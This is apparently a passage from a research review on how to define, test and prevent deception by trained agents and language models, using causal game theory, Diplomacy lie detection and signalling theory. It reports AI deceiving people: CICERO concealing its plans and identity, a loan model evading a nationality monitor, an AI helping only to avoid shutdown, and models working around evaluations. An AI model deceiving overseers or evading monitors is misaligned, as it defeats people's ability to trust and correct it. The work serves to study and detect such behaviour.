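A third approach is to look at what each side stands to gain. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a lie detector for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players hide their plans but not their roles, since everyone knows who plays which country. The lies in the training data came from people rather than language models.

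The detector translates a message into a formal proposal, such as "Italy supports Austria's army in Serbia, and Austria stays put". It then uses the value function of CICERO, a Diplomacy agent developed by Meta, to estimate the future reward each player can expect from a given combination of moves. From these estimates it calculates three numbers:

- The bait is how much better off the target would be by accepting the proposal than by following its own plan, if the proposer keeps its word.
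- The switch is how much the target would lose, after accepting, if the proposer broke its word.
- The edge is how much a proposer who intends to break its word gains when the target accepts.

In the paper's example, Austria asks Italy for support in Serbia but could use the opportunity to move into Trieste. The bait is 0.054, the switch is 0.102 and the edge is 0.011, so Italy would lose about twice as much from betrayal as it would gain from cooperation.

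Unlike stated beliefs, these three values measure temptation and risk. If Italy reports that it trusts Austria with probability 0.80, we still don't know whether misplaced trust would hurt Italy. The detector can also give a warning before anyone moves. But it doesn't measure whether Italy believed the offer, and an honest ally's proposal may have the same three values, because relying on anyone creates an opportunity for betrayal.

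For this reason, the detector also uses the wording of the message. A small neural network combines the three values with a numerical summary of the message and outputs a probability of deception. Its training examples come from twelve games in which players marked their own messages as true or false. The 17,289 messages include 842 lies, but only 286 of these are about moves, the kind the three values can capture. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that their detector is more accurate than a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, and that a language-model approach flags many true messages as deceptive.

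### Does asking change the game?

Unlike speech labels and proposal values, belief elicitation requires questioning agents during play, and the questions may affect the beliefs they are meant to measure. A crewmate that has just written down who it suspects may respond differently to the discussion that follows. If its first answer remains in its prompt, it may also repeat that answer to stay consistent, which would make the discussion seem less influential than it was. Or it may treat the second question as a hint that its answer should have changed.

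Asking the questions could also change votes. A crewmate that might otherwise follow the last speaker may vote for the player it rated most suspicious, because it has just listed probabilities for everyone. This would help the crew and make detection skill look more important for winning than it is in an ordinary game.

Mirakhor reports tests that remove the memory, speech and debate rules one at a time, but none that removes the questions. A direct test of the questions' effect would run the same match-ups three ways: with no questions, with questions whose answers remain in the prompt, and with questions put to a separate copy of the agent that takes no further part. If votes and win rates were the same in all three, the questions would probably be harmless. If only the second version differed, researchers could keep asking but discard the answers before play continued. An even easier test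 would be to question a random half of the crewmates in each game and compare their votes with those of the others.

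## How can intent be added to a belief-based definition?

To distinguish a red player that chops trees to hide its role from one that chops them at random, we need to know why each one acted. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) proposes testing whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome it wanted was going to happen anyway. This test doesn't require looking inside the agent. The paper's definition of deception combines it with a form of belief that can be identified from behaviour.

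### Games as causal diagrams

A structural causal game represents a game as a diagram of causes and effects. Chance variables describe the environment, such as each player's role. Decision variables are the agents' actions, and utility variables are their payoffs. An arrow into a chance or utility variable means that it depends on the variable at the other end. An arrow into a decision variable means that the agent can observe the variable at the other end before acting. *Discovering Agents* (2022) calls these two kinds of arrow dependence edges and information edges.

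Every chance variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values. A decision variable has no such rule until the agent chooses a policy, as Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, and we can calculate the probability of any outcome.

We can also ask what would happen if someone outside the game changed one variable, for example by making an attack impossible. The other agents might keep their policies and act differently only if they see something different, or they might know about the change and choose new policies to suit it. In the test of intent, which relies on the second kind of response, we hold an outcome fixed and ask which policy the agent would then prefer.

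### The war game

Ward and colleagues' main example has two agents, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which it is. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack.

T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and otherwise nothing. S earns 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for the action that suits it, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Suppose T attacks only when S retreats:

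| S's strength | S's action | T's response | S's payoff | T's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | No attack | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | Retreat | Attack | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | No attack | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Retreat | Attack | 1 | 1 |

S gets a higher reward from defending whether it is strong or weak, so it always defends. T therefore learns nothing about S's strength from seeing it defend, and T does best to leave S alone, which is the right choice 90% of the time. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

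The belief scores described earlier give different results for whether S deceives T in the rare case where S is weak. T gives "S is strong" a probability of 0.90 both before and after S defends, so a before-and-after comparison gives zero. But if S had followed an honest policy of retreating when weak, and T had known this, T would have learned the truth. Compared with that alternative, defending leaves T 2.30 nats (−ln 0.10) further from the truth.

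### Belief as acceptance

Ward and colleagues replace degrees of belief with acceptance. An agent accepts a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently after observing that it is false. In the war game, T leaves S alone, as it would if it saw that S was strong, but it would attack if it saw that S was weak. T therefore accepts that S is strong, which is a false belief whenever S is weak.

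Acceptance turns a probability into a yes or no, and the payoffs determine the threshold. In the war game, T would behave the same way at any probability of "strong" above 0.5. If attacking a weak S earned T 10 rather than 1, and S kept defending, T would expect 1.0 from attacking and 0.9 from holding back, so it would attack. By this definition, T would then believe that S is weak despite assigning that a probability of only 0.10. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is the relevant notion for agents that have reasons to influence each other's behaviour, but they acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

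To test for acceptance, an experimenter has to reveal the hidden fact to the target and see how the target acts, but doesn't need a probe or any questions. This is easy in theory but harder with a trained network. Blue soldiers in Rescue the General, for example, have no input for other players' roles, so the experimenter would have to train a version that has one.

### Checking the three conditions

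In Ward and colleagues' definition, S deceives T about a proposition if all of the following hold:

- S intends to bring about T's decision.
- T believes the proposition, and it is false.
- S does not believe the proposition.

T has a false belief when S is weak, as shown earlier. To check S's intent, suppose that T never attacks, whatever S does. A weak S would then earn 3 by retreating but only 2 by defending, so S would switch to the honest policy and raise its average payoff from 2.9 to 3.0. This means S defended when weak in order to prevent an attack, so the intent condition holds.

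S also doesn't believe that it is strong. Believing a proposition requires acting differently if it is false, and S would defend either way. All three conditions hold, so the weak S deceives T.

The definition excludes mistakes, such as Steffi's two mistakes about the philosophy talk. In one of the paper's examples, a tennis umpire wrongly calls a ball in. His call depends on what he sees, so he believes it, and the condition on S's own belief is not met. In another example, a submarine honestly reports the location of a minefield but noise garbles the message, so the intent condition is not met.

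Under the behavioural reading of S's belief, however, an S that always defends doesn't count as believing that it is strong, even when it is strong and knows it. If a weak S sincerely but wrongly thought it was strong, and would have defended anyway, the definition would treat it as a deceiver.

The intent condition also has a gap, because it concerns T's decision rather than T's belief. Suppose T gives "strong" a probability of only 0.40, so it would normally attack. Every S, strong or weak, openly offers T 0.3 to hold back. T now expects 0.7 from holding back and 0.6 from attacking, so it accepts. If T had seen that S was weak, it would have attacked for a payoff of 1. T therefore counts as believing that S is strong, and a weak S meets all three conditions, even though it has only paid a bribe and T still gives "strong" a probability of 0.40.

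One way to close this gap would be to add T's belief to the diagram, between S's action and T's decision, and apply the test of intent to that belief. In the war game, a weak S would retreat if T were going to believe S was strong whatever S did. In the bribery case, S would still pay if T's belief were fixed at 0.40.

An earlier version of the theory did not require intent. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes an AI that is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not. The AI gains 1 for helping if it is aligned and loses 1 for helping if it isn't, but it also gains 10 if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. It therefore always helps. In this version, an agent has an incentive to deceive if it has an incentive to influence the target's decision, that incentive would vanish if the target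 could see the hidden fact, and the target acts differently than it would if it could see that fact. Unlike the 2023 definition, this one also covers deception that is only a side effect of pursuing something else.

### The same false belief with different reasons

Small changes to the war game can remove S's intent without changing T's false belief. Suppose fog hides S's action from T. Because S is probably strong, T never attacks, so a weak S is free to retreat. When S is weak, T's belief is still false, but S did nothing to cause it, so S has not deceived T.

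Now suppose the fog lifts, and a weak S earns its extra 1 by defending instead of retreating. S and T behave exactly as they did in the original game, but a weak S would now defend even if T were never going to attack. According to the test used so far, preventing an attack was not S's reason for defending, so there is no deception.

That verdict is questionable, because S now has two reasons to defend, and either would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) discuss the same problem in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, the source of Ward and colleagues' test. In their example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he gains 50 from each death. If Rufus was going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. So if we ask about each death separately, he seems to have intended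 neither.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes such that, if they were all certain to happen anyway, another action would be at least as good. For Louis, this set contains the deaths of Rufus and Sibella, so he intended both. If he had wanted only Rufus dead, the set would have contained only Rufus's death, and Sibella's would have been a side effect.

We can apply this to the S that prefers to defend if the model lists its payoff for a suitable action separately. Always defending earns S an average of 3.0. Defending only when strong would earn 2.9 if T were guaranteed not to attack, and 2.8 if S were guaranteed the payoff for a suitable action. S needs both guarantees to reach 3.0. The smallest set therefore includes T not attacking, so S intended that too and has deceived T after all.

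| Version of the war game | What a weak S does | Deception, testing one outcome at a time | Deception, testing the smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Defends | Yes | Yes |
| Fog hides S's action | Retreats | No | No |
| Weak S prefers to defend | Defends | No | Yes |
| Weak S prefers to defend, and S doesn't mind attacks | Defends | No | No |

In all four versions, when S is weak, T assigns a probability of 0.90 to S being strong, so T's belief is 2.30 nats from the truth. A measure of that distance could not distinguish the four versions.

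### Intending an outcome in some situations only

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first determine which variables an agent intends to affect. They then say that the agent intends the best outcome it considers possible. For example, if a doctor operates on a patient who dies, the doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) shows that this second step can go wrong. In its example, an algorithm recommends addictive videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the algorithm even more reward. This is the best outcome for the algorithm, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition it is the only one the algorithm intends, even though the algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep.

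The 2024 definition therefore asks in which settings the agent needs the guarantee. A setting fixes everything that chance decides in one play of the game. An agent with policy π intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

average payoff from π ≤ average payoff from π′, with the intended outcomes held as they would be under π

The guarantee applies only in the chosen settings, and the definition requires that no smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough. In the original war game, always defending earns S 2.9, while the honest policy earns 2.8. Guaranteeing that T won't attack a strong S leaves the honest policy at 2.8, because T wouldn't have attacked it anyway. If T is instead guaranteed not to attack a weak S, the honest policy earns 3.0, which is more than always defending earns. Compared with the honest policy, then, S intends to prevent an attack only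 when it is weak.

This precision matters in the war game's second equilibrium, where S always retreats and T attacks only if S defends. T is just as wrong about a weak S as before. But a weak S would retreat under the honest policy too, and only a strong S gives up its preferred action to avoid an attack. By the 2024 definition, with the honest policy as the alternative, the weak S does not intend to prevent an attack and so does not deceive T. The 2023 wording, which doesn't separate settings, suggests that it does, because S would change its policy if T were never going to attack.

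*The Reasons that Agents Act* also proves that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its payoff. This explains two of the verdicts in the table. Fog removes the arrow from S's action to T's decision, and when S doesn't mind attacks, there is no arrow from T's decision to S's payoff.

### Preventing deception during training

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), Sahbane, Ward and Åslund turned the three conditions into a program that checks a policy in every possible setting. (In their worked example, they write that S does not believe it is weak, but the definition requires that S does not believe it is strong.) They trained S with a very simple form of reinforcement learning, kept T's policy fixed, and compared two ways of preventing deception.

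The first, path-specific objectives, cuts the arrow from S's action to T's decision during training, so S has no reason to influence T, much as in the foggy version. The second, shielding, starts with a policy that the researchers know to be safe. Whenever it finds a better policy that passes the deception check, it switches to that policy and uses it as the alternative in the next check.

Sahbane and colleagues used a second game, in which S reports a hidden number (0, 1 or 2) and T then bets on what it is. S usually gains if T bets correctly, but in 10% of games S gains more if T bets on the next number up (or on 0 if the hidden number is 2). T should still follow S's report, because the report is right at least 90% of the time.

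| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but S learns nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

In the betting game, S can earn something only by influencing T, so removing the arrow leaves S with nothing to learn. Shielding, by contrast, blocks only influence that fails the deception check.

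The paper gives these verdicts without scores, but it does report payoffs for the war game, where honesty lowers S's average from 2.9 to 2.8 and raises T's from 0.9 to 1.0. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. Each game lasts one step, T never adapts, and the program can check every setting because there are only two in the war game and six in the betting game. The shield uses the same check that defines success, so any policy it accepts counts as honest by design.

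### Which alternatives should count?

The test of intent compares the agent's policy with a set of alternatives that someone has to choose. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a man has two job offers with the same salary. The salary is worth 5 to him, and having to work is worth −1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first job, for a total value of 7.

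If the alternative is not working, staying at home would be worth 5 to him with the salary alone and 3 with only his girlfriend's admiration. Only both together, worth 8, would make it as good as the job he chose, so he intended both. If the alternative is the second job, he would earn the salary either way. That job would be worth 9 if it also brought his girlfriend's admiration, so he intended only to impress her.

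The same thing can happen in the war game. Suppose the only alternative to always defending is always retreating. Even if T was certain not to attack, always retreating would earn S 2.1, less than the 2.9 from always defending. So if we test one outcome at a time, S does not count as intending to prevent an attack, and the weak S does not count as a deceiver. A shield that used this test and started from "always retreat" would accept the deceptive policy. Looking for the smallest set can correct the error, but again only if the model lists S's two payoffs separately.

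Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with the default, which is often doing nothing, or with what society expects or considers moral. They accept that people may disagree about the right model. For deception, the natural comparison seems to be an honest policy. The war game has an obvious one, but it is less clear what an honest red player in Rescue the General would do. It might attack openly or stay away from blue, the same options that gave different belief scores for the chopped tree.

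### Payoffs and causal models

The test also requires the agent's payoffs, and an agent may pursue something other than the reward used in training. *The Reasons that Agents Act* discusses agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and one agent learned to run there. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end. Anyone who used the training reward as the agent's payoff would have wrongly concluded that it intended to get the coin.

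The paper therefore adds a behavioural version of the test that needs no payoffs. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent behaves differently. Another CoinRun agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was right in front of it, so it intended to get the coin. The behavioural and payoff-based tests agree if the agent always finds the best policy after any change to the game, and departs from an alternative policy only when doing so earns it strictly more. Few trained agents are likely to meet these conditions exactly.

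Ward, MacDermott and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on the language model GPT-4. In one conversation, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help. In another conversation, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but continued when the user said "apple". These are single demonstrations rather than measured rates, and neither involves deception.

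A guarantee can also mislead the experimenter. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. If so, their causal model of the situation did not match GPT-4's. Alternatively, the added sentence may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

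The same difficulty would affect a test of an impostor in Among Us. We could tell the impostor that nobody will vote against it and see whether it stops giving a false alibi. If it stops, it may have been lying to avoid the vote, but what we told it may also have changed its understanding of the game.

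## Is intent needed, and could behaviour reveal it?

An experimenter could avoid these difficulties by using a definition of deception that does not require intent. Animal researchers have a reason to drop the requirement, since a butterfly that looks like a poisonous species fools birds without intending to. A trained policy may be more like the butterfly than like a person who deceives on purpose.

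### Benefit in place of intent

In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that covers such cases. In his model, a sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the actual state or raises the probability they assign to a false one. Misinformation is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and this benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

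Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain why a definition of deception can refer to the sender's benefit instead of its intent. Any definition has to separate deception from accidents. The sender's intent does this, but so does its benefit, because natural selection makes signals that benefit the sender more common, which explains why receivers keep making the same mistake.

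Training has the same effect on a policy. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* treats the rewards in Skyrms's model as mechanical, so whatever earns a reward happens more often, whether or not anyone enjoys the reward. If red soldiers win more often when they chop trees in front of blue soldiers, training will strengthen that habit, and blue's mistakes will no longer be due to chance.

### When does a signal mislead?

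Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. Your probabilities change from one third each to one half, one half and zero. If the ball is under the first cup, your probability for the second has wrongly risen, so by Skyrms's definition the empty cup has misinformed you. Fallis and Lewis reject this because you have correctly ruled out one of the cups. They count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, and they leave open how to measure accuracy.

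That choice can reverse the verdict, as a reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* helps to show. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, east, south or west. The seeker knows that two-thirds of witnesses point the right way and one-third point the opposite way. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so the KL distance to the truth falls from 1.39 to 1.10 nats. But the probability for south rises from 0.25 to 0.67, so the seeker heads south, directly away from the object.

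The Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all the states, rises from 0.75 to 0.89, so by that measure the witness did mislead the seeker. Like the KL distance, the BBM bonus depends only on the observer's probability for the true role. In a comparable game with four roles, it would therefore penalise this successful lie by 0.29 nats.

The predator that imitates its prey's mating signal, mentioned earlier, is a harder case. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, both species are fireflies, and a prey firefly entering a new area assigns probability 1/3 to finding a mate, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. While prey still trust the signal, a predator's flash lowers the probability they assign to a predator to zero. Once prey have adapted, the same flash raises that probability to 1/3, because it rules out an empty area. The flash now makes the prey's belief more accurate, but the predator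 still catches the prey.

Fallis and Lewis initially accepted that the flash stops being deceptive at that point and becomes merely sneaky. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, revises this by giving signals content that can be false, so that the mimic does deceive. Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett also separate a signal's meaning from the probabilities it conveys. They take the meaning from the part of the game in which both sides want to communicate. The flash therefore means "mate here", which is false when a predator sends it, however well the prey have adjusted.

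This approach works for signals that both sides also use honestly. It helps less in Rescue the General, where soldiers chop trees to score points or to hide, and chopping a tree has no agreed meaning that could be false.

### A gain compared with what?

Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis construct a game in which this comparison fails. In one state, the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal, 0 if the receiver knows the truth and 12 from a signal that conveys nothing. By Skyrms's standard, the misleading signal is deceptive because 4 is more than 0. However, the sender averages 4.5 in that state, more than 4, so selection will make the misleading signal rarer, and sending it may have been a mistake from the start.

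Many reinforcement-learning methods also make an action more likely only if it earns more than the policy's average reward in the same situation. An experimenter who finds a misleading action should therefore compare its reward with that average, as well as with the reward for being honest. Early in training, a policy may mislead in many ways that further training will soon remove.

Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that theories like Skyrms's judge signals one at a time and so condemn arrangements that serve both sides. In Skyrms's main example, two of three types of sender use the same signal, and the receiver responds with a compromise that suits both types. The game's payoffs give these averages:

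| Arrangement | Sender's average payoff | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No signals | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Each type has its own signal | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Two types share a signal | 10.0 | 8.7 |

The receiver would prefer to know everything, but it does much better with the shared signal than with no signal. Martínez sees the two players as jointly running a communication channel with limited capacity, and considers it short-sighted to call one of the channel's signals manipulative. Fallis and Lewis also deny that this signal is deceptive, because it only rules out a false state.

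### The signalling definition applied to AI

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* adapts this tradition to AI systems. It classifies a signal as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
- The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief.
- That belief conflicts with what the signaller believes.

The last condition excludes Steffi's honest mistake about the philosophy talk without reference to intent. But it requires researchers to work out what the deceiver believes, which Skyrms's theory avoids. The receiver's belief also need not be false. If a potential gain is enough for deception, Sartre's prisoner deceived his interrogators even though he accidentally told them where his comrade was.

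One objection is that a lucky error could meet these conditions. For example, a language model might invent an academic reference and get a high rating from an impressed user. According to the survey, however, a strategy leaves three observable signs: the signal becomes more likely when it is more useful, it recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time, and controlled experiments show that it changes the receiver's belief and action. A single invented reference wouldn't show these signs. If high ratings taught the model to invent references regularly, that would count as deception by the survey's criteria, whether or not the model had any aim.

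The reply is less convincing for ordinary ambiguity. A seller who gives vague answers knows more than the buyer, so their beliefs differ, and the seller may profit from the difference. The definition doesn't specify how large the difference must be, or require that the answer make the buyer's belief worse. Vagueness can also be useful, habitual and effective, so the three signs don't exclude it. Adding Fallis and Lewis's requirement that the signal reduce accuracy would exclude most of these cases.

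### Intent as something to test

The alternative is to keep intent but look for it in behaviour. Ward and colleagues do this by asking whether the agent would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed. Starace and colleagues adopt this definition because researchers can test it by intervention. They use it to decide whether eight published studies count as deception research, and then how strict each study's safeguards should be.

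One of the cases studied is CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy agent. Its developers wanted it to be largely honest and trained it on a truthful subset of game messages. But it discards draft messages that would reveal a hostile plan, and it played 40 games against 82 people without telling them it was a program. Starace and colleagues conclude that it deceived these players about its plans and its identity.

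This case shows how easily people can overlook intent when they apply the definition. Starace and colleagues say they assess intent from a system's design, so an outcome is intentional if it is the reason for the system's structure. Yet they acknowledge that deception was not CICERO's design goal, and they base their verdict on what CICERO led people to accept. They also check the definition's conditions against published descriptions and report no interventions of their own.

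Their wording also changes one condition, requiring that a deceptive algorithm would behave differently if the false proposition were true. In Ward and colleagues' war game, the weak agent always defends and would also defend if it were strong, so it deceives under the original definition but not under the reworded one. The change would also exclude a red soldier that imitates green perfectly, even though blue has the least chance of seeing through that disguise.

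### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers can yet attribute intent reliably. Testing a detector for strategic deception requires examples that are definitely strategic and others that definitely aren't, and they argue that the field doesn't have enough of these examples.

*Measuring Deception in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Agents' Beliefs* borrows a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape and can't stop. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but does so by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then run out to play. It has given its owner a false belief, but may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think.

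Smith and colleagues suggest distinguishing the dog from the poker player by watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining anyway, it has probably learned a habit. In their view, a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice belongs in the same category, since it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

Their loan example is closer to a trained game-playing policy. In it, other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It might have planned this, or just acquired a tendency to criticise some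 nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect the second, simpler explanation to be right because the task was so narrow, but say only further investigation could tell.

Roleplay also makes it hard to infer a language model's intent from its behaviour. In one test, a prompt casts the model as a secret agent who has a security breach to hide from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was safe, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and expression. It may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction. When the researchers told it to stop roleplaying, it almost always did.

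Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think Gemini had probably accepted the claim, in which case it was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

These examples reflect a general problem of inference. Knowing any two of what an agent wants, what it believes and what it does helps us infer the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, but with a language model we may know neither its wants nor its beliefs, so several combinations of the two could explain the same reply.

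This doubt is weaker for agents trained on a game. Red soldiers in Rescue the General have no character to play. The experimenter also knows the reward, although an agent may learn to pursue something other than that reward, as the CoinRun agent did. The soldiers' actions affect the game, so researchers don't have to rely on what the soldiers say. The question about the dog remains, because training can produce a habit that looks exactly like a plan.

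### One policy, three questions

Suppose training rewards a red soldier only for winning. It learns to chop trees near blue soldiers, who still assume that red players rarely chop, so the probability they assign to it being red reliably falls from 0.30 to about 0.10. This happens even though the reward does not depend on beliefs. Solly, another system that Starace and colleagues examine, developed in a similar way. It learned liar's poker by playing against itself, and came to use one type of bid to bluff more often than human players do.

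Under the signalling account, the red soldier deceives blue if chopping earns more reward than red's average action because blue is mistaken. But chopping might earn more because the trees block blue's shots, which wouldn't be deception. Researchers therefore need an experiment to show why training kept the behaviour, even if their theory of deception doesn't require intent.

Ward and colleagues would ask whether red would choose another policy if blue were certain to hold its fire. Smith and colleagues would ask whether red chops because of what blue will think or because blue's presence triggers a habit. A habit can spread through training because it misleads, so a red soldier could deceive by the signalling account and still fail Smith and colleagues' standard for strategic deception.

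Ward and colleagues' question can be tested in two ways. If we take away blue's weapon and continue training, even a simple habit will fade once it takes up time and earns no reward, so this test shows what behaviour the reward was sustaining. If we take away the weapon but keep the policy fixed, red's behaviour will change only if red detects that blue is unarmed and uses that information. Researchers need to report which test they ran, because the same soldier can pass one and fail the other.

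### What the tests can establish

Three red soldiers could all chop trees in front of blue and lower blue's belief equally. The first might earn a small reward for each tree, the second might chop out of habit whenever blue is near, and the third might chop to stop blue from working out the soldier's role. The table shows what we expect each soldier to do if it understands the changes.

| Change | Chops for the reward | Chops out of habit | Chops to hide its role |
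|---|---|---|---|
| Blue is near but can't see red | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Blue already knows red's role | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Blue has no weapon, policy fixed | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Blue has no weapon, training continues | Continues | Stops, if chopping is costly | Stops |
| Researcher edits red's estimate of blue's belief | No effect | No effect | Changes its action |

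A one-way screen that hides red from blue while leaving blue visible could help test whether red's chopping is a strategy or a habit. Removing blue from the map would prove little, because red would stop chopping in either case. If red stops chopping when the screen is in place, its behaviour depends on what blue can see, which a habit triggered by blue's presence can't explain. A more specific habit, such as chopping only when there is no screen, still could. If red keeps chopping, it may not understand screens, so it needs experience with them in other situations before the test.

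One test, as in the sceptical owner example, is whether the agent's behaviour changes when the target already knows the truth. If blue has just watched a red soldier shoot a teammate, the soldier has no cover left to protect. If it keeps chopping, it is probably acting out of habit, although it might have misjudged what blue saw. If it stops, it is treating an informed target differently from an ignorant one. It might have learned this as another simple rule, so the evidence is stronger if the target learns the truth in a way that never occurred in training.

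**Whether misleading blue benefits red.** Removing blue's weapon tests whether red's behaviour depends on the threat. It doesn't show that the benefit comes through blue's belief, because a soldier that uses trees as a shield would also stop once the weapon was gone. The one-way screen helps separate these explanations, since a shield is useful against stray shots even when blue can't see. Varying how dangerous the weapon is would be more informative than only removing it. If red chops more as the weapon becomes more dangerous, that would be the first of the signs in *AI Deception*, a signal that becomes more likely as it becomes more useful.

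To test whether red uses a model of blue's belief, a researcher could use a probe to find a part of red's network that follows blue's suspicion of red. The researcher would then change that part to represent less suspicion, as if blue had already been fooled. If red stops chopping and goes looking for the general, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, red's action depends on something that tracks blue's belief. That something might still be a simpler quantity, such as how likely blue is to shoot. Even a model of blue's belief wouldn't imply an intention to mislead, because a soldier trying to get its teammates to recognise it would need one too.

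A failed edit is weak evidence that red has no such model, for the reasons given earlier. Smith and colleagues add the extreme case of a system that is just an enormous table of stored responses. Its answers could look strategic, but its internals would contain no pattern for a detector to find. They hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, an internal model of the target would be good evidence of strategy, but its absence would not rule strategy out.

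The internal test can also fail for agents whose rewards do depend on beliefs. BBM uses red's estimate of blue's belief to calculate the bonus during training. If the policy doesn't take that estimate as input, editing the estimate after training won't change the agent's behaviour, and the agent may be acting on habits it learned from the bonus.

In Rescue the General, some green players misled others without a bonus. The most useful test of these players would be to disarm the other soldiers and continue training. If green remained equally hard to identify, the confusion would probably be a by-product of how it collects trees. If green became easier to identify, its earlier behaviour had probably persisted partly because it helped green avoid attacks. The fixed-policy tests could then show whether green takes account of who is watching.

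### Which purposes need intent?

Someone who only wants to limit harm can often ignore intent. *Formalizing Deception*, an online essay, defines deception entirely by its effect on a decision. In its example, a police officer, Alice, questions a suspect, Bob, while an all-knowing observer, Judy, wants Alice to reach the right verdict. Any set of Alice's observations is deceptive if Judy would prefer her to decide without it. If Bob is innocent, his truthful admission that he was the last person seen with the victim may therefore be deceptive, while a convincing alibi he invents is not.

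This is plainly wrong as an account of what people mean by deception, and a commenter on the essay distinguishes information that misleads from an action intended to mislead. But the account suits Alice's purpose because it picks out whatever makes a wrong verdict more likely. Smith and colleagues take a similar view of chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Developers can measure this behaviour and train chatbots to do it less without deciding whether the chatbots meant to deceive anyone.

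Starace and colleagues also base safeguards on what a deceptive system could do, much as biologists classify germs by the danger they pose. They ignore the researchers' motives, partly because nobody can verify them at scale and partly because anyone can reuse a published method for another purpose.

Belief scores from one game are not enough to predict what an agent will do in another. Suppose two soldiers have the same effect on blue's belief, but one chops trees out of habit and the other does it to hide its role. If we remove all the trees from the map, the first soldier loses its disguise, while the second may start walking beside the green soldier instead. A good test of this difference would be to block one way of misleading blue and see whether the agent switches to another, provided its policy stays fixed.

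This also limits how much harm developers can reduce without considering intent. Training away each misleading behaviour as it appears may work if the behaviours are only habits, but an agent that aims to cause a false belief can look for another method that the developer isn't measuring. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception because a model that knows it is being evaluated might work around behavioural checks.

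Blame usually depends on intent too, but not necessarily the agent's. A commenter on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* says that many people use intention to decide whom to punish, but that he would rather know what kind of optimisation is working against him. For a trained soldier, that optimisation includes the reward its developers chose. Starace and colleagues hold developers responsible for understanding what they build, and don't accept ignorance of a system's deceptive function as an excuse. On that view, developers are equally responsible whether their red soldier misleads out of habit or plans each disguise.
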